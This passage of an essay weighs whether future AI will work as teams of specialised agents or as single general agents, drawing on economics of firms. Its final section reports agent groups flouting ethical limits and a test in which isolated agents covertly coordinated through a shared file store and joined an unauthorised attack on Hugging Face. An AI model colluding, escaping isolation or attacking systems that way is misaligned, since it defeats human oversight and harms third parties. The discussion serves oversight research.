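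The advantage is smaller than this suggests. If the large model needs 10 trillion tokens, each of the hundred smaller ones needs 1 trillion, for a total of 100 trillion. Developers would have to find ten times as much text or train many of the specialists on the same text. In the second case, the specialists would store much of the same general knowledge a hundred times. Drexler adds that specialisation has other drawbacks, such as the need to find experts who can choose the training data and check the results.

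### Superintelligence from many agents

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed superhuman collectives in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Collective superintelligence*, a wiki entry based on the book, defines such a collective as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Current systems include existing organisations, so a company doesn't qualify just by outperforming every individual. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, such a system would be especially good at tasks that split into parts its members can do in parallel.

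Bostrom's definition doesn't require specialists. A million copies of one general model, each investigating a different drug, could meet it.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI could first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents, none of which is general on its own. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might search for news and company filings, another extract the figures and a third run code to find trends, while a coordinator combines the results. They expect cost to encourage such networks, because the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks. There might be no clear moment when a patchwork becomes general, so they propose watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects.

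A single agent could do the whole job in the financial example if it had a search engine, a document reader and permission to run code, so the example doesn't show that several agents are necessary. Tomašev and colleagues also based part of their case on the weaknesses of agents in 2025. Most of those agents couldn't reliably finish software tasks that take a person three hours, but single agents have since completed much longer ones.

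*From AGI to ASI* (2026) starts from agents that are already general and describes how they might combine into superintelligent groups, such as fully automated corporations. Such groups could form even if general intelligence first arrives in a single model. They would be a success for collectives, but not evidence that narrow specialists can replace a generalist.

### The case for one general agent

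In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) describes a dilemma for Drexler's services proposal. Making each service more powerful makes its safety harder to ensure, but weaker services are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a single agent.

Many complex tasks don't divide cleanly. When Ngo wrote his comments on Drexler's ideas, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of them, formed from conversations and reading, and he kept revising it as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that writes essays. Ngo accepts that a general system may have parts, but if any useful component counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one. He objects to requiring people to specify or understand each part's job, because networks that learn their own internal structure tend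 to do better.

Ngo also expected different services to need many of the same abilities. Legal and medical services, for instance, must both read documents, weigh evidence and explain their conclusions, so it may be cheaper to train one system to do both jobs. If that system could also learn new jobs quickly, it would be hard to distinguish from the general agent that Drexler considers unnecessary.

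Language models support this objection. When asked in 2018 whether a system with general learning and universal competence would be more useful, Drexler replied that he didn't think it was coherent to train one system on everything. He asked what single reward could cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots. Training on the single objective of predicting text has since turned out to teach a model both chemistry and Greek, but not how to play tennis.

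It is less clear how many tasks are hard to divide. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, Epoch AI agrees that teams offer large gains only when the parts of a task need little shared context. It expects most economically relevant tasks to meet this condition, but calls the actual share an open problem.

*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an online essay, goes further than Ngo and questions whether economics applies to general AI at all. People need prices because knowledge is scattered among them, as Hayek argued, and contracts because they can't directly verify one another's commitments. If a single AI system could observe and direct all its parts, it would need neither, just as one half of a brain doesn't buy services from the other. On this view, specialisation and trade are ways around human limits, and economists who expect them among AI systems wrongly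 treat them as features of intelligence in general.

Some readers replied that even a general model needs different information for each job and can't hold all of it at once. The author answered that one model could switch between jobs, and that the information specific to a job is probably small, since people become competent at most jobs within six months to three years. The answer is convincing on skills. A model that reads a hospital's files in the morning and a bank's in the afternoon is still a generalist, even though it uses different information for each job.

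The essay's main argument, though, applies only to the parts of one system under one owner. Most firms don't use prices to settle every question between their own departments, but they still trade with other firms. Similarly, a hospital and a bank might run identical copies of a model and still need a contract with each other, because they have different aims and don't want to share their records.

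### Which human limits apply to AI

The analogy with firms therefore depends on which human limits AI systems share, and on what else might keep the systems separate:

| Limit on people | Does it apply to AI? | What can take its place |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time to learn everything | Mostly not | The cost of training and running large models |
| Knowledge can't be copied | Not between identical copies, partly between models that have learned different things | Private data |
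| Speech is slow and loses detail | In a weaker form | Limits on how much a model can read at once |
| Interests conflict | In a weaker form between copies, fully between owners | Security boundaries |

A person who spends ten years studying law can't spend the same years studying medicine, but a developer can train one model on both by using thousands of chips at once. This removes the source of the specialists' advantage in Becker and Murphy's model.

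Specialists can still win while the generalist is mediocre. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, give an example with coders, who score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers, who score the reverse. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills, which makes a weakness in either skill costly:

competence = 2/(1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder or a writer alone has a competence of 1.8. Together they average 5 for each skill, so their competence is 5. An AI system that scores 4 for both skills has a competence of 4, which is better than either person but worse than the pair. Adding more copies of the system doesn't help, because they all have the same skills. A system that scores 6 for both beats the pair, so the pair's advantage, which Imas and colleagues call "mosaic intelligence", lasts only until a single system is good enough at both jobs.

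Cost may preserve some division of labour after that. Suppose a large model costs 10 cents per question and a small one costs 1 cent. If the small model tries every question first and passes on the 10% it can't answer, 100 questions cost $2 instead of $10. As in Garicano's hierarchies, this works only if the small model can flag the questions it can't answer. This arrangement also divides questions by difficulty, not by subject, so the small model could be a weaker generalist rather than a specialist.

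Copying knowledge is much easier for AI than for people. An employee may need years to teach a colleague skills that are hard to put into words, but a copy of a model has all the original's skills, even those nobody can describe. Human experts are therefore scarce and can charge high wages, whereas a company can run another copy of an expert model for the price of the computing power.

But copying becomes harder once the copies have learned different things. Suppose one copy spends a year on a hospital's cancer ward and another on its heart ward, and both update their parameters as they work. Replacing the heart-ward copy with the cancer-ward copy would transfer what was learned about cancer but erase what was learned about hearts. The hospital would have to merge the two or train one on the other's records, and in the merging experiments some abilities got worse. Ownership also limits copying,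 because a rival hospital can't copy a model or use patient records it has no access to.

Agents can also communicate faster than people, by sending whole files instead of describing them in a meeting. But the recipient still has to read the files, and if they are too long to take in at once, it needs summaries, which may leave out something important.

Drexler expects models to avoid some of this by exchanging their internal numbers directly instead of text. For now, though, they still lose information when passing on work. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which this was one reason teams of language models failed on 41 to 87% of tasks. These rates don't show how a single agent would have done, but they suggest that fast communication isn't enough for good coordination.

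Conflicts of interest are weaker between copies of a model than between employees, who have their own careers. Copies can still conflict if, for example, one is instructed to cut costs and another to improve quality. Agents that work for different companies may have the same conflicts as those companies.

Security is another reason to divide work even between identical copies. An agent that reads emails from strangers may come across hidden instructions from an attacker, so a careful company wouldn't let it also make payments. The company could give that job to a second copy that never sees the emails. The two copies would have the same knowledge but different permissions.

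The differences between AI and people have opposing effects on specialisation. Specialists are less necessary because AI systems can learn and be copied more easily. But faster communication and fewer conflicts make it easier to divide up work, which in Becker and Murphy's model leads to larger, more specialised teams. AI systems may therefore gain less from specialising than people do, but also have less trouble coordinating, and we can't tell from the history of firms which effect is larger. The analogy works best where cost, ownership or security keeps systems apart, and worst where the only reason for having several is that no single one can know everything.

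### Firms without people

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel developed *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. It describes companies in which every worker and manager is an AI system that can do almost anything a person can. Patel says he is 25% sure that it is roughly right.

In this account, a company could make as many copies of its best engineer as it could afford to run, and could copy whole teams that worked well together. Copies of the chief executive could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, so that every decision followed the same plan. A central model would send out specialised copies and later absorb what they had learned. It could learn from every conversation its copies had with customers, whereas a human chief executive sees only summaries of what happens in the company.

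Patel still expects a lot of specialisation, because complex skills seem to take up much of a model's capacity while facts take up little. He points out that a model with 7 billion parameters already holds more knowledge about both particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert, and 7 billion is less than 1% of a trillion. A plumbing model and a physics model might therefore contain most of the same facts but have different skills.

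The cost of each role would depend on how much computing power it used. Google might spend $100 billion a year on its AI chief executive, which could simulate many strategies before choosing one. A successful company could also copy itself, including its methods and culture, which human firms can't do reliably because they depend on particular people.

Following Coase, Patel expects firms to grow much larger as internal coordination becomes cheaper. He doesn't think a single firm would necessarily take over the economy, because a firm's plans need an outside test, which profits and losses provide. Private data would also still matter. General Motors could run copies of an engineer as good as Tesla's, but it wouldn't have the driving records that Tesla used to train its cars.

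Copying is the most plausible part of this account, since companies already run many copies of the same model. Merging is the most speculative, because the experiments on it combined only a handful of specialists, far fewer than the thousands of copies Patel has in mind. Copies also share blind spots. If all 30,000 managers are copies of one model, a mistake in its judgement can affect every department, and there will be no manager with a different background to notice it.

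Imas and colleagues offer a formula for how large such firms might become. Output per worker in a firm of m workers is

competence × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

where φ measures the gain from dividing up the work and c measures how well the workers coordinate. If c is below 1, output per worker is highest when

m = φ/(1 − c) − 1

Competence doesn't appear in this second formula. More capable workers make a firm more productive, but only better coordination or a greater gain from dividing up the work makes its best size larger. With the φ of 1.75 that Imas and colleagues use, the best sizes are:

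| Coordination, c | Best number of workers |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.97 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

If AI systems reached a c of 1, a larger firm would always produce more per worker, though demand for its product could still limit its size. Imas and colleagues say current models are still fairly poor at coordinating, and they cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. They also admit that the formula is somewhat ad hoc.

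The example also uses the same φ for AI as for people, but φ could be much lower for AI. Much of what people gain from dividing up work comes from having less to learn, and copies that already know everything they need wouldn't gain in this way. If φ were only 0.5 for AI, the best size at a c of 0.75 would be one worker instead of six. Copies might still benefit from working in parallel or having less to read, so their φ wouldn't have to be zero.

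### Whether many agents are easier to oversee

Drexler expects services to be easier to control than a single general agent, even if nobody understands how each one works inside. People can decide what information a service receives, which other services it can contact and how much computing power it can use. People can also have some systems propose solutions and others look for flaws. Drexler argues that collusion between these systems will be difficult if they are different enough and the critics have no memory of earlier exchanges.

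Tomašev and colleagues likewise suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern, because messages between agents are easier to observe than reasoning inside a network. They propose a controlled market in which each agent has a known owner, puts down a deposit that it loses if it causes harm, and must stop if activity becomes abnormal. But they warn that responsibility is hard to trace when many agents contribute to a result, and that people may be unable to check a very large number of decisions.

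Some part of the system also has to choose which services to use. Ngo argues that an overseer able to combine services for any new task would need broad knowledge and the ability to carry out long plans, so it could be as dangerous as a general agent. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too. If so, the two would disagree about whether such an overseer could compete with a single agent. Drexler warned in 2025 that a coordinating model with few abilities of its own could direct enormous resources.

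Competition could also weaken human oversight. Ngo expects that if chief executives can no longer improve on an AI system's advice, companies will let the system make the decisions, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of agents on 12 tasks in which they acted as a consultancy or a software team. The groups achieved business goals better than single agents did, but complied less well with the ethical standards they were set. The difference remained after the researchers excluded cases where a system refused the task. Human raters who didn't know which system they were judging also found it.

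Records of the agents' work suggest that those with a narrow task overlooked ethical limits on the whole project, and that well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. In an advertising campaign, for example, one agent might identify the people most likely to respond, many of whom have gambling problems, while another writes the advertisement without knowing who will see it. A group with independent critics and strict limits on access might do better, but the result is evidence against assuming that dividing work makes it safer.

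Keeping agents apart can also fail. Imas and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared store of software files and used it as a message board. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown of coordination because the agents weren't doing their assigned tasks, but they did coordinate well enough to mount an attack. The agents left 70,000 messages. At ten seconds per message, one person would need more than 190 hours to read them all, so human overseers would need automated help to notice such an attack in time to stop it.
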